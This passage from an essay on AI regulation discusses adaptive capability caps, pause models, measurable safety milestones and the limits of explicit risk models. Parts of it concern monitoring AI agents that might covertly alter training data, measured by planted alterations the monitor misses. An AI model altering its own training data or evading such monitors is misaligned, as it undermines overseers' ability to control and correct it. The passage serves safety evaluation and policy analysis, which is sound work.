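Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, this adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows or wants. With a finite number of technology levels, it is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator never has reason to abandon later. That matters because a company that expected the rule to change might slow down or speed up to influence the next one.

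A small invented example shows where the benefit comes from. A system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. At full scale it produces a benefit of 10 a year if it is safe and a loss of 30 a year if it isn't, and nobody can withdraw it. Over two years,

launch now: 2 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) = 4

wait a year, learn the truth, launch only if safe: 0.8 × 10 = 8

wait a year, learn nothing, launch anyway: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

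Waiting a year doubles the expected value if the developer resolves the question in that time, but halves it if the developer learns nothing. An adaptive cap is therefore most useful when a developer has a way to learn, and a developer would learn little from the quiet months in Gan's scenario.

The guarantee also protects only against the regulator's ignorance about the company. It still requires the regulator to have correct starting beliefs and a correct idea of what future evidence will mean. *Robust Technology Regulation* concedes that there is some tension in a regulator trusting its own expectations while assuming the worst about what the company knows. Canada's fishery managers regularly revised their cod estimates, but this helped little while the catch rates were misleading.

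The reason for changing a cap also matters. The AI Futures Project would let the US relax its risk threshold if China sped up. That may be sensible in a race, but the systems would be no safer than before. A developer should say beforehand which results will raise a cap and which will lower it. Otherwise, it can justify any convenient change by saying it has learned something.

### Milestones that measure the unknown

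Some milestones should exist to improve the model. Ludwig and colleagues recommended actions that are informative, reversible and sensible under several hypotheses. An AI developer can commit to measuring an important unknown by a certain date, whatever the result.

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could feasibly publish to help determine whether AI research compounds. The largest gaps are in data on how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A company could promise to publish these figures every quarter. Outsiders could check whether it had published them, but only an auditor could check their accuracy.

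Safety productivity is harder to measure, but a company could begin with one route to catastrophe. Suppose the invented company's monitoring misses 80 of 1,000 planted alterations. After three months of safety research, it misses 50 of 1,000 new ones of the same difficulty. In the units of Gan's model, the research has added

ln(80 / 50) = 0.47,

or 0.157 a month. That would be a 14.5 percent reduction each month in the chance of missing an alteration. The sample is still small, and the 95 percent range runs from about 4 to 24 percent a month. With 10,000 alterations in each test and the same miss rates, the range would narrow to about 11 to 18 percent.

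The company could then try the improved monitoring on its next model. If the gain disappears, safety knowledge doesn't carry over as Gan assumes, and learning early is worth less. These results would give the company one measured value to compare with Gan's 8.3 percent, which came from a guess about a policy. They wouldn't measure the productivity of safety research as a whole, because other dangers may respond differently.

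A repeat of the laboratory trial could be another such milestone. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. A trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent. That is expensive, but developers already base costly safeguards on assumptions about this rate. Easier tasks or a longer trial might also help, because more people would finish.

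### Does refusing to model help?

People who build these models often answer critics by saying that everyone uses a model, and that those who refuse to write theirs down only hide their assumptions. There is a lot of truth in this. A government that orders a six-month pause without a calculation is still assuming that six months will achieve something. Unlike a statement that safety research needs "more time", Gan's model made it possible to see that a pause helps much less if the lab spends it serving customers, and that safety productivity is the number to argue about.

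But an explicit assumption can still be wrong, and putting a number on it can make people trust it more than they should. The cod quotas were based on explicit models, which made overfishing look responsible for several years. People who rely on a model can also overlook what it leaves out. The lab in Gan's model always follows the rules, for example, so his calculations can't help a government choose between a rule that companies will obey and a stricter one that they will evade.

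Developers also have options that depend less on a model. The invented company can keep agents from changing training data until its monitoring passes a test. It can see why this helps without knowing how likely an attempt is, and it needs the model only to decide how strict the test should be. It could publish the requirement as "380 of 400, assuming a 20 percent chance of an attempt, which is an untested staff judgment", so that anyone who thinks the chance is higher can work out a stricter requirement.
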